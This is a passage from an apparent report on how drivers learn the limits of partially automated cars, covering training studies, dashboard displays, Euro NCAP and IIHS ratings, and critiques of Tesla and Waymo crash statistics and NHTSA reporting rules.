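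Drivers may also know some limits much better than others. In *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?* (Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues, 2025), ten Iowa commuters received the manual and two training sessions, then used Autopilot on a divided highway for a working week. Of the nine who gave interviews afterwards, eight knew not to use the system on ice. Only two knew that none of the car's systems would respond to roundabouts, junctions and red lights, and four thought Autopilot could handle all three. The training hadn't covered these situations, and the drivers hadn't encountered most of them.

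The AutonoDrive drivers in Washington were likewise more realistic about snow than about a car moving over from the next lane, though nine people are too few for reliable percentages. Drivers may judge what is difficult for the car by what is difficult for them, and they find ice and snow hard but stopping at a red light easy. If so, a short warning would help more if it mentioned red lights rather than snow.

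Manuals can help if someone makes sure drivers learn what is in them. DeGuzman describes a simulator study by Carney, Gaspar and Horrey (2022) that compared three groups: people trained from an owner's manual, owners with six months' experience of adaptive cruise control, and people with neither. When drivers had to take over speed control, the trained group was fastest and the group with neither was slowest. However, in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, another simulator study, drivers who had read about the system's limits still reacted more slowly to a malfunction than people do when driving manually.

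That study suggests showing an explanatory video on the car's screen and keeping the feature locked until the driver has watched it. Tesla already requires drivers to click through a warning before they first use FSD. The warning says the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", according to InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers*. This is much easier to remember than a list of road types. It doesn't tell drivers where the system is weak, but it gives them a good reason to keep watching everywhere.

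### Teaching limits or teaching responsibility

Researchers disagree about what to teach drivers. Some want to teach an accurate list of the car's limits, because a driver who doesn't know that her car ignores stationary vehicles has no reason to brake early for one. Others reply that nobody can remember the whole list, so drivers should instead learn that they are always responsible and must keep watching.

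Airlines faced this problem earlier and began by adding pages about automation to pilots' operating manuals. Casner and Hutchins (2019) say this was impractical because there was too much to learn and remember. They recommend training drivers on at least 26 points about the automation, the driving task and drivers' own weaknesses, such as poor vigilance. DeGuzman doubts that this could work soon, because drivers don't have to take any training and may abandon a long course.

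Decent evidence suggests that drivers handle a particular limit better if they already know about it. In a simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2015), drivers who knew that adaptive cruise control doesn't react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they approached one. In a survey by Dickie and Boyle (2009), drivers who were unaware or unsure of the system's limits were more willing to use it in conditions it couldn't handle. The survey is weaker evidence, because cautious people may both read more about limits and take fewer risks.

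Explaining how the sensors work seems to help less. Boelhouwer and colleagues (2019) told some people with no experience of driver assistance about the car's sensors and their ranges, and tested whether they could decide when they would need to take over. They did no better than people who were told nothing about the system. DeGuzman attributes this to how hard it is to remember and apply such facts in changing traffic. A driver can follow a rule such as "brake for stopped cars yourself" without knowing a sensor's range, but to use the range they have to estimate distances, work out what the sensor can detect and predict what the car will do, all within a few seconds.

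DeGuzman and her supervisor Birsen Donmez have tested the two kinds of lesson directly. DeGuzman began with a survey of 364 North American drivers, 102 of whom owned a car with adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance. It had 89 questions about what the two systems can and can't do, which suggests how long a full list of limits would be. Among people who had never used the systems, knowledge was related to trust, and trust predicted willingness to do other things while driving. Among owners, knowledge had no significant effect on either. A list of limits may therefore influence first-time buyers more than owners, though a survey can't prove this.

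DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, showed each of 61 people one of two training videos about driver assistance. One focused on situations where the systems might not work, and the other on the driver's role. Before the video, after it and at least four weeks later, participants watched 16 dashcam clips, half of which required the driver to take over, and said whether they would step in.

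Using both kinds of clip let the researchers separate judgement from caution. If H is the share of the necessary take-overs that a driver makes, F is the share of clips in which she takes over needlessly, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose a driver steps in for six of the eight dangerous clips and two of the eight safe ones, which gives her a d′ of about 1.35 and a bias of 0. After training, she steps in for seven dangerous clips and three safe ones. Her d′ rises only slightly, to 1.47, while her bias moves to −0.42, so she has mostly become readier to take over whether or not a clip is dangerous. A test that used only dangerous clips would have made this look like better judgement.

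The groups did not differ significantly in how well they knew where the systems would fail, or in how appropriately they chose when to take over. But those who had watched the limits video trusted the systems less in the safe clips and were more inclined to step in whether or not they needed to. In interviews, some people who had never used driver assistance became less interested in it after learning about its limits. This supports the earlier worry that frank warnings can put people off, at least when the warning is a list of failures.

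Deciding to step in while watching a video is very different from watching the road for an hour. For *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), DeGuzman et al. put 47 people in a driving simulator with driver assistance and a system that monitored their attention. Some were trained on the limits of the driver assistance, some on the driver's responsibility, and some received no training. Each person then faced eight events in which the car had to slow down to avoid a collision, and drivers could anticipate each one from visible cues.

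Before any cues appeared, the responsibility group made fewer glances of three seconds or more at another task than either of the other groups. At 60 mph, a car covers about 80 metres in three seconds. When the events came, people trained on limits took over more slowly than both the responsibility group and people with no training. Perhaps they were trying to match what they saw to the list, or assumed that a situation not on the list was safe, but the experiment can't confirm either explanation. The evidence that responsibility training reduces long glances is clearer than the evidence that it makes take-overs faster than no training would.

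The study also gives some support to teaching examples. Responsibility training had extra benefits in the kinds of event it had covered, where drivers spent more of their time looking at the warning cues. The combination of the general message and a few concrete cases may therefore have been the most useful part. Each group had only about 16 people, so it would be unwise to base a national training programme on these results.

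A test-track study by Victor and colleagues (2018) casts doubt on both approaches. They gave drivers classroom training on the limits of a system that steered and controlled speed, and reminded them during the drive to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Thirty per cent still drove into a stationary inflatable car in their lane. In interviews, many of those who crashed said they had trusted or expected the car to deal with it. They had been told about both the system's limits and their own duties, but apparently still thought this car would stop for this obstacle.

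Drivers can know that they are responsible and still not change their behavior much. Nearly all the Washington drivers knew that they had to watch the road, but many still felt freer to eat or make a phone call. Watching is also hard. Monsaingeon and colleagues point out that people struggle to keep their attention on a monitoring task when little happens, and their minds wander when the task is easy and monotonous. A Level 2 driver should always pay attention, but she can't do it equally well for every minute of a long journey. If she knows a few of the car's limits, she can tell when a lapse would be most dangerous.

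The experiments are fairly good evidence against giving drivers long lists of limits, and weaker evidence against teaching limits at all. A sensible course would begin with the driver's duty and then teach a few things people wouldn't guess the car can fail to handle, such as stationary vehicles and red lights. Drivers tend to forget limits they never meet on the road, which is another reason to keep the course short and repeat it.

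### Displays that show the car's limits

A display can show drivers a limit when it applies, so that they don't have to remember it, but this works only if they understand the display. In the IIHS study of the 2017 Mercedes, half of the 80 volunteers first had a brief introduction to the icons. Almost everyone could tell when the cruise control had changed speed or detected a vehicle ahead. Most people in both groups struggled when the system had not yet detected a vehicle because it was out of range. The car icon was then grey, just as it is on an empty road. To understand the danger, a driver had to see the vehicle through the windscreen and realise that the display should have been showing it.

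More informative displays show how close the system is to its limits. Monsaingeon and colleagues built one for a simulator and tested it with 40 drivers over three weeks. The drives included bends, traffic jams, fog and missing lane markings. Half the drivers had an ordinary visual display. The others also had sounds from the headrest, signals through the steering wheel and an indicator in peripheral vision that showed when the automation was nearing a limit.

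A car with a map can calculate in advance whether a bend will exceed the limit of its steering assistance. Sideways acceleration is v²/R, where v is speed and R is the radius of the bend. On a bend with a radius of 300 metres, it is about 3.1 m/s² at 110 km/h and 1.6 m/s² at 80 km/h. If the steering assistance stops working at 2.5 m/s², the car can warn a driver travelling at 110 km/h before she reaches the bend.

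The richer display improved drivers' attention, their awareness of what the car was doing and their trust in it, though the effects depended on the situation. Drivers also learned more about the automation's limits, but didn't necessarily drive better when it handed back control. The volunteers were aged 39 to 65 and needed a positive attitude to automation to take part, so sceptical or younger drivers might respond differently.

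Other experiments have found that displays can also improve driving. In studies by Helldin and colleagues (2013) and Seppelt and Lee (2019), both reviewed by DeGuzman, drivers took over faster at the automation's limits when a display showed how reliable the automation was or how close it was to those limits. A study by He, Kanaan and Donmez (2021) added information about surrounding traffic to a display that already showed the automation's capability and asked the driver to take over when necessary. Drivers with the extra information kept larger gaps from other vehicles.

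Drivers may be willing to consult such a display. In one experiment in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, people who had experienced the system's limits spent more time looking at the instrument display than people who hadn't. Both groups looked away from the road about 20 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between them. Experiencing failures seems to have made drivers check the system more without making them watch the road more. A display that showed the car's current weaknesses would at least be where those drivers already look.

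The NHTSA crashes show the main weakness of this approach, which is that a car can't warn the driver about a problem its software hasn't detected. It can announce an approaching bend because it has a map, but if the software fails to detect that glare has blinded the cameras, the display shows no warning. That is worse than having no display, because the driver may take it as confirmation that all is well.

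Designers also have to decide how easily an alert should go off and how loud it should be. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked why. There might be a good reason, since drivers ignore alarms that go off too often. But without a chime, a driver who is looking at the scenery won't notice the message. NHTSA has asked for counts of true and false alarms and any studies of whether drivers notice the alerts, which is the right evidence for judging the change.

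### Experiments outside driving

Researchers have also tested whether people use other AI systems better when they know the systems' weaknesses. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 Americans to judge from personal data whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. Most had help from an AI model that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only its answer, while others were also shown its overall accuracy, its confidence in each answer, or how accurate it had been for similar people.

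Any information about the model's performance improved people's results. Those who saw its confidence or its accuracy for similar people were also better at judging when to trust it, and accuracy for similar people helped slightly more. The equivalent for a driver would be a display reading "95 per cent in rain like this" instead of a claim about all roads.

The experiment also shows how hard such information is to produce. Behzad and colleagues trained a second model to predict when the main model would be wrong, and its predictions were right only 66 per cent of the time. They selected the main model's errors so that the confidence or accuracy figure was misleadingly high in half of them. A car that overestimates how well its vision works in fog would falsely reassure its driver in the same way.

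In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, telling people about a specific weakness of the AI helped. They learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's answer, even though the lesion was the same. Their calibration did not progressively improve as they judged 15 cases, so a little practice did not replace the disclosure.

Participants in both experiments sat at a screen and had no other task. They judged one case at a time, whereas a driver has to notice when a new one begins, often while nothing on the road seems to have changed. The results support giving people specific information about conditions, but don't show whether a driver would use it in time.

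### Limits the car enforces itself

A company can also build a limit into the car, so that the system won't switch on outside its operational design domain, or hands control back to the driver when the car leaves that domain. The driver then doesn't need to remember the limit. How well this works depends on what the car has to detect.

| Limit | What the car needs to detect | How far it can enforce the limit |
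|---|---|---|
| Edge of the mapped roads | Its own position | Fully, and it can warn in advance |
| Maximum speed | Its own speed | Fully |
| Heavy rain | Wiper speed, camera image or weather reports | Mostly, if engineers choose a sensible threshold |
| Fog, dust or glare | Loss of detail in its own cameras | Only when that detection works |
| A pedestrian about to step out | The person's intention | Not at all, though it can avoid whole streets |

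The Salehi interviews suggest that enforcement could save drivers from having to learn some of a system's limits. Four of nine people wrongly believed that Autopilot could handle roundabouts, junctions and red lights. If a highway system can be switched on only on highways, that mistake can't lead anyone to switch it on at a junction. The mistake could still matter at the end of a slip road, where a driver might expect the car to stop at the lights.

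A system that won't engage in fog is safer than one that disengages in fog partway through a drive, because the driver is already in control. If the system has been steering for an hour, she has to take over in the conditions she is least ready for. She can be caught unprepared even when the car detects its limit perfectly, as happened in Washington when the Cadillac handed back control without notice. The time a car takes to recognise a limit, alert the driver and disengage therefore matters to her as much as the limit itself. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long FSD takes to do each of these in poor visibility, and whether it slows the car in the meantime.

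Enforcement also changes what a driver can infer when the system is on. If it never turns on in conditions it can't handle, she is right to treat its being on as good evidence that it can cope. If it is blocked in heavy rain but not in glare, the same reasoning will mislead her on a sunny evening, and she may reason this way precisely because it was blocked in the rain. Tesla similarly advises owners that the absence of a warning from its driver-monitoring camera doesn't mean it is safe to stop paying attention. A company that enforces only some limits therefore has to tell drivers clearly which ones it leaves to them.

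Driverless taxi companies can take this further, because they decide whether to offer a ride. An operator can use forecasts and reports from its whole fleet to decide when to suspend service in a storm, so it doesn't have to rely on each car to detect problems with its own cameras. Suspending service loses fares, which gives the operator a reason to measure how well its cars handle rain instead of stopping them whenever it rains. Passengers still need to know that service may stop in bad weather, especially if they are counting on it to get home.

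## Independent test results and manufacturers' safety statistics

Manufacturers choose what to say in names, advertisements and manuals. Test ratings and crash statistics should be better guides, because a worse car should get worse results. But drivers can learn from those results only if they know what was measured and what it was compared with.

### How Euro NCAP grades driver assistance

Euro NCAP has graded Level 2 motorway systems since 2018 (*Assisted Driving gradings*). Its current criteria, set out in the *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), took effect in January. Testers award up to 100 points in each of three categories. Vehicle assistance covers how well the car steers and controls its speed. Driver engagement covers what the maker tells drivers, how the car monitors them and how easily they can steer against the system. Safety backup covers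 what the car does when a sensor fails, the driver falls asleep or a collision is close.

The total is out of 200, because only the lower of the first two scores counts:

assistance competence = the lower of vehicle assistance and driver engagement

total = assistance competence + safety backup

A car needs 160 points for "very good", 140 for "good", 120 for "moderate" and 100 for "entry". Its vehicle assistance score counts only up to its driver engagement score, and the safety backup score is added to that. For example, a car that scores 90 for vehicle assistance, 70 for driver engagement and 85 for safety backup gets 155 points, which is "good". Perfecting its steering and speed control would leave the total at 155, but raising driver engagement to 80 would bring it to 165, which is "very good". The cap makes sense for Level 2 because a car that steers better gives its driver more reason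 to stop watching the road.

The system's name, marketing and instructions account for 25 of the driver-engagement points. A system gets ten if its name includes "assist" or a variant, five if the name is neutral, and none if it includes "auto", "pilot" or another term that implies too much automation. "Tesla Assisted Driving" would get ten, "BlueCruise" five and "Autopilot" none. Testers also check advertisements, brochures and the company's website, which together are worth five points. A single picture of a driver with her hands off the wheel of a moving car loses all five, so the AutonoDrive photograph in the Washington experiment would have lost them. The other ten points are for a quick-start guide and a handbook that explain the system's limits.

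A better name alone could raise the invented car's rating from good to very good, but it would not raise the rating of a car whose vehicle assistance was already the lower score. Full marks for "assist" are also a little generous, because in the 2017 survey by Abraham and colleagues the word seemed to confuse people about who was assisting whom.

A high score for safety backup can make up for a low score for driver engagement. A car with 50 points for engagement and 90 for backup has a total of 140 and is still graded good. Buyers therefore need the separate scores as well as the grade.

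City driving counts for very little in the grade. Roundabouts, junctions, traffic lights, stop signs and curves are worth 0.6 points each, or three points in total out of 200. The grade accounts for bad weather mainly through a test in which the laboratory covers the car's sensors one at a time. Most of that test's points go to a system that does not start with a sensor covered, or that switches off within two minutes of losing one. At 110 km/h, a car travels 3.7 km in two minutes. Software can probably also detect a covered lens more easily than fog or low sun.

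ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports the 2025 gradings, which Euro NCAP made before the current criteria took effect.

| Grade | Cars |
|---|---|
| Very good | Kia EV3, Porsche Macan, Renault 5, Toyota bZ4X |
| Good | Mazda CX-80, Xpeng G9 |
| Moderate | MG ZS, Tesla Model S, Volvo EX30 |

Sagathevan (2025) reports that the Macan scored 85 per cent for assistance competence and 92 per cent for safety backup. Tesla's results disappointed Euro NCAP, according to Business Motoring's *Euro NCAP scores Kia, Toyota high on assisted driving*. The small Renault beat the far more expensive Model S, so neither price nor a reputation for advanced software predicted the grade.

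### Crash stars and safeguard ratings

Euro NCAP's star rating is separate, and buyers are more likely to have seen it. Euro NCAP gave the updated Tesla Model Y five stars, with 91 per cent for protecting adults and 93 per cent for protecting children. It also tested the Volvo EX90, which has lidar, a laser sensor that many companies use for automated driving. Volvo was making the lidar optional, and Euro NCAP was satisfied that this did not affect the results because the sensor played no part in the safety performance it assessed.

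From 2026 the stars cover safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026). The assistance tests now affect the star rating in one small way. A car with a Level 2 system loses its driver-monitoring points in the star rating unless it gets at least half marks in the assistance tests for both driver monitoring and cooperating with the driver's steering. A buyer can infer from five stars that the car protects people well in a crash and probably brakes well in an emergency, but not how reliably it steers itself for an hour or whether it stops at red lights.

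IIHS has a narrower focus than Euro NCAP. It rates the safeguards meant to keep a Level 2 driver attentive and prevent misuse, such as monitoring of the driver's eyes and hands, and alerts that become more insistent. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (IIHS, 2024) rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal, and only one, Teammate in the Lexus LS, acceptable. A system that steers well enough to bore its driver can still be rated poor if it does little to stop her from looking away.

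These ratings are now old for products that change by software update, and the IIHS (2026) news list for May to October has no new safeguard ratings. The list does include the 2026–27 Tesla Model Y winning Top Safety Pick+, the institute's highest award, in September. IIHS had rated the safeguards of both Tesla systems poor in 2024, so a buyer who has heard only about the award could easily assume that the safeguards also rated well.

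### Tesla's miles between crashes

Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on, against one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, according to The Next Web (2026). That would make FSD about eight times safer. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) adds figures from earlier in the year for Teslas that people drove themselves. The size of FSD's advantage depends heavily on which group of drivers it is compared with.

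| Comparison group | Miles per major collision | FSD's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Average US vehicle | 660,000 | 8.0 times |
| Tesla driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |

The last row is the relevant one for somebody who already owns a modern Tesla and is deciding whether to switch on FSD. The first row mostly compares new cars with old ones. Reuters (2026) found that the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, and carmakers added many crash-preventing features between those model years.

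The first row also compares different kinds of crash. Tesla counts a collision involving its own cars as major mainly when an airbag or a similar device fires. For the national average, it uses federal data on crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to fire an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. He calculated that Teslas on FSD or Autopilot went about three times as far between crashes as the national average, compared with the ten times Tesla claimed at the time. He warned that other flaws remained.

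Tesla defends the baseline by saying that, of the three federal databases it considered, the one for tow-away crashes came closest in severity to its own definition. But Reuters points out that this database also records whether airbags fired, so Tesla could have matched the definitions. Tesla acknowledges that its national estimate has limitations, and calls the comparison with manually driven Teslas the most direct and statistically valid one.

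Tesla is largely right on that point, because the cars and the crash sensors are then similar. In its evidence for European regulators, Tesla makes this comparison separately for each class of road. It reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with FSD in North America in 2025, or 1.7 to 3.2 times as many miles per collision. Tesla has since added data from about 70,000 European users, collected between April and August 2026, according to EVwire.

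Drivers choose when to use FSD, and the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that they tend to use it on easier miles. If low sun makes the system switch off, or a driver takes over before a junction she dislikes, the difficult part of the trip counts as manual driving. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact. If a driver takes over from a failing system and crashes eight seconds later, the crash counts as manual driving. NHTSA uses 30 seconds, which will include some crashes unrelated to the system, so a careful company would publish crash counts for both time limits.

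Some of Koopman's other objections are weaker. He compares Tesla's crash rates on and off highways with federal death rates on rural and urban roads, and finds a large discrepancy. But crashes on fast country roads can be rarer than city crashes and still kill more people. He also notes that a very severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it to Tesla. This matters a great deal for counting deaths, but it also happens in manual driving, so it would bias a comparison with manual driving only if one side lost more data than the other.

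Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving. That seems a little too noncommittal now that Tesla has reported an advantage for FSD in every road class. Readers can still reasonably doubt that the advantage is as large as 2.4 times, and the claim of eight times has very little support.

### How road mix can create a false safety record

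Suppose that human drivers and an automated system both crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in cities. People use the system mostly on motorways.

| | Share on motorways | Share in cities | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 |
| System | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 |

The system looks 2.4 times safer (3.1 ÷ 1.3), although switching it on does not change the crash rate on either kind of road. Even if it crashed 50 per cent more often than a human on both kinds of road, its overall rate would be only 1.95, and the company could truthfully advertise 37 per cent fewer crashes per mile.

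An analyst can correct this by comparing the system with human drivers on each kind of road, or by weighting the system's results to match where humans drive. With the human weights, the system's rate in the first example is 3.1 and its advantage disappears. Tesla separates highways from other roads, but the federal crash data do not, so Tesla estimated the national figures for each by applying the ratio of highway to other crashes among its own manually driven cars. Those estimates are reliable only if other Americans' crashes divide up in the same way.

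Separating highways from other roads may not be enough either. A straight interstate and a winding state road can both count as highways, and Koopman cites Pennsylvania data in which state highways without controlled access had 6.5 times the death rate of the turnpike.

### Waymo's figures and an outside check

Waymo's safety is easier to compare with that of human drivers in one respect, because no human in the car decides when to switch the system on. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and compares its crashes with a human benchmark for the same cities.

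| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and traffic volumes for each city, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the parts of the city where Waymo drives most. Location matters a lot, since the human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. They also raise the human injury figure because about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower.

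*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier peer-reviewed journal article by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. The company lets anyone download the identifiers of the crashes it counted. It acknowledges that no comparison between human and automated driving is perfect.

IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked the claim with a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They began with 1,692 federal crash records from several companies for July 2021 to December 2024, and had 736 left after removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where a human was driving. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. The answer was yes or "maybe" for 22 per cent. Waymo cars without a human driver were involved in 64 of these crashes over about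 50 million miles.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. That is 68 per cent fewer, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, though this was based on few miles. Waymo's cars very rarely drove into the back of another vehicle.

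The analysis was more independent than the data. Waymo supplied the mileage, and the companies wrote the crash descriptions, some of which they had redacted entirely. Teoh and colleagues also couldn't match the human drivers to the neighbourhoods or hours in which Waymo operated. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty, which reduces injuries even if the driving is no better.

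David Zipper of MIT is more sceptical. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* quotes his view that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven one. Zipper wrote this in January, before the IIHS study. The data still don't include an exactly equivalent human trip, but two quite different methods have both found an advantage for Waymo, and both would have to account for road mix very badly for that advantage to disappear. Neither comparison includes freeways, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) stresses that the result holds on a limited scale. Passengers shouldn't assume it applies to another company's taxis.

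Critics of a company can also choose an unfair comparison. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles of Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, or one per 57,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's own figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles and an estimate of one crash per 500,000 miles for Americans generally, and concluded that the robotaxis did four to eight times worse. But robotaxi companies must report many minor collisions that an ordinary driver would not report. If only a third of the 14 were serious enough for a police report, the rate would be one per 170,000 miles. That would still be worse than either benchmark, but by much less, and it would be based on only about five crashes.

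### Why claims about deaths need so many miles

Fatal crashes matter most and are the hardest to measure. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, worked out the problem in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans then suffered about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same death rate λ, its chance of driving m miles without a death is e^(−λm). To be 95 per cent confident that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, the company needs to drive until that chance falls to 5 per cent:

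m = ln(20) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years without a death to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers, and a single death would increase the number of miles required. Showing a modest improvement over humans takes billions of miles because the two rates are so similar.

The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers in those areas would have had only about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have had none about a third of the time. Small counts also make Waymo's result for serious injuries much less certain than its results for injuries and airbag deployments. The serious-injury result is based on about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58.

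Fleets are much larger than they were in 2016. Tesla owners were driving more than 20 million miles a day on FSD early this year, according to Drive Tesla Canada, enough to cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in two weeks. The fleet has now passed ten billion miles. At the 2016 death rate, that distance would involve about 109 deaths. Tesla therefore has enough miles to estimate a death rate, but Koopman found none in its November 2025 report. Tesla said it gave none because its automatic crash reports don't record whether anybody died. Koopman replies that Tesla has to report deaths to NHTSA anyway.

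It is still hard to collect enough miles in particular conditions. If one mile in fifty is in heavy rain, a fleet has to drive almost 14 billion miles to collect 275 million in heavy rain. Even Tesla's owners would need nearly two years to drive that far, which is much longer than one software version lasts.

### What companies must report, and what they may withhold

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required American companies to report certain crashes if the car's automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed the reporting rules from 16 June 2025.

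| Type of system | Reportable before the change | Reportable now |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Death, hospital treatment, fired airbag, tow-away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user involved | The same, but without tow-aways |
| Levels 3 to 5 | All of these, and almost any other contact or damage | All of these, and damage above $1,000. Smaller damage counts only in some cases, such as when the automated car hit something |

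The number of reports could fall after that date even if the cars drive no differently. Waymo (2025) noted the new rules when it updated its figures that September. Anyone comparing 2024 with 2026 has to allow for the change in rules.

NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written description of the crash. NHTSA can reject these requests. Drivers would most need these details to judge whether the same thing could happen to them. Senators Markey and Blumenthal wrote in a letter that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts this information, and asked why NHTSA allows it (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

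Companies don't have to report how far their cars drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the public reports unless a company volunteers its mileage, as Waymo does. NHTSA reconsidered the reporting rules this year and received comments from IIHS and Consumer Reports (2026), among others. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, the agency kept the existing requirements and declined to add mileage. It described the reporting order as an early warning of defects, not a way to produce "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and said it could ask for mileage in an investigation. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will reopen the question of whether to require mileage.

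NHTSA's position is defensible for an agency looking for defects, since one alarming crash can justify an investigation whatever the mileage. But it leaves buyers with company statistics that no outsider can check. In June the two senators asked NHTSA to require companies to disclose mileage, fleet size, road type, operating conditions and the method behind any safety claim they make publicly. Reporting mileage by month and place, which Teoh and colleagues also recommend, would probably do the most good for the least effort, because companies already have the data.

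### Do ratings and statistics improve trust?

Hardly any published experiments test whether safety ratings and statistics help people calibrate their trust in automated cars. A direct test would show people a real rating, crash rate or safety certificate, then measure whether their trust moved closer to how the car performs in particular conditions. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. In an experiment by Behzad and colleagues, people who saw an AI model's accuracy for similar cases judged better when to trust it, but those figures related directly to the decisions they were making.

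A crash rate will probably work less well for Level 2 drivers because it measures the system and an attentive human together. Suppose a system makes an error that would cause a crash once every 10,000 miles, and drivers catch 99.5 per cent of these errors. The result is one crash per two million miles. If that figure reassures drivers and they then catch only 98 per cent, there is one crash per 500,000 miles. The original figure is no longer accurate because drivers' response to it has quadrupled the crash rate, even though the software is the same.

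Reuters reports that in November 2025 Elon Musk showed Tesla shareholders a chart claiming "85% less crashes". He told them that Tesla was almost comfortable with letting people text and drive, and would look at the safety statistics before allowing it. Those statistics come from drivers who were supposed to be watching the road, so it is risky to use them to decide whether drivers can look away. Tesla's finance chief had earlier told investors that a car being "10x safer" on FSD would drive sales, so the company evidently expects such numbers to influence buyers.

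Passengers in self-driving taxis do not have to supervise the car, but a low crash rate may still not persuade people to ride in one. Tech Brew reports evidence that people hold self-driving vehicles to a higher standard than human drivers, so some may refuse a taxi that drives more safely than they do.

Researchers could settle much of this with an inexpensive experiment. They could show one group of buyers the claim of eight times, a second the 2.4 times from the fairer comparison, a third separate figures for rain and dry roads, and a fourth no figures. The buyers would then estimate how often the car fails in several conditions and drive it in a simulator while a camera recorded where they looked. Until somebody does this, the case for publishing better statistics will have little experimental support.

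### What a useful disclosure would contain

A company could put most of what buyers and drivers need on one page. The entries below are for an invented Level 2 system.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Software version and dates | Version 8.2, March to August |
| Who was responsible | Owners, who were supervising |
| Conditions | 60 million miles on city streets, including 2 million in heavy rain |
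| Failures | 30 crashes that fired an airbag. Drivers took over every 400 miles in the dry and every 60 miles in heavy rain |
| Comparison group | The same model, driven manually on similar streets in similar weather: 36 such crashes over the same distance |
| What counts | Any crash within 30 seconds of the system being on |
| Uncertainty | Chance could explain the gap between 30 and 36. Two crashes in heavy rain are too few for a rate |

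This company couldn't honestly advertise that its system prevents crashes. It could tell drivers that they will have to take over almost seven times as often in heavy rain, which is more useful to them than a crash rate. Take-overs are an imperfect measure, because nervous drivers step in unnecessarily and drivers who trust the car too much step in too late. But they happen often enough that the company can measure their rate for each software version within days.

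Tesla tracks the miles between driver interventions on FSD. Former employees told Reuters that two large screens in its Utah office displayed this figure. One of them said it "would go up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement from one update to the next.

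## What drivers learn from using the system

Driving the car corrects some of the false beliefs that buyers get from a misleading name or advertisement. But it can correct a belief only if something happens on the road to contradict it. A driver may use a good system for years before that happens, so the harm from misleading marketing can last.

### Three descriptions of one cruise control

Beggiato and Krems tested this in a driving simulator in 2013. They gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of an adaptive cruise control system: a correct one, one that left out the system's problems, or one that added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway with the same system, three times in six weeks.

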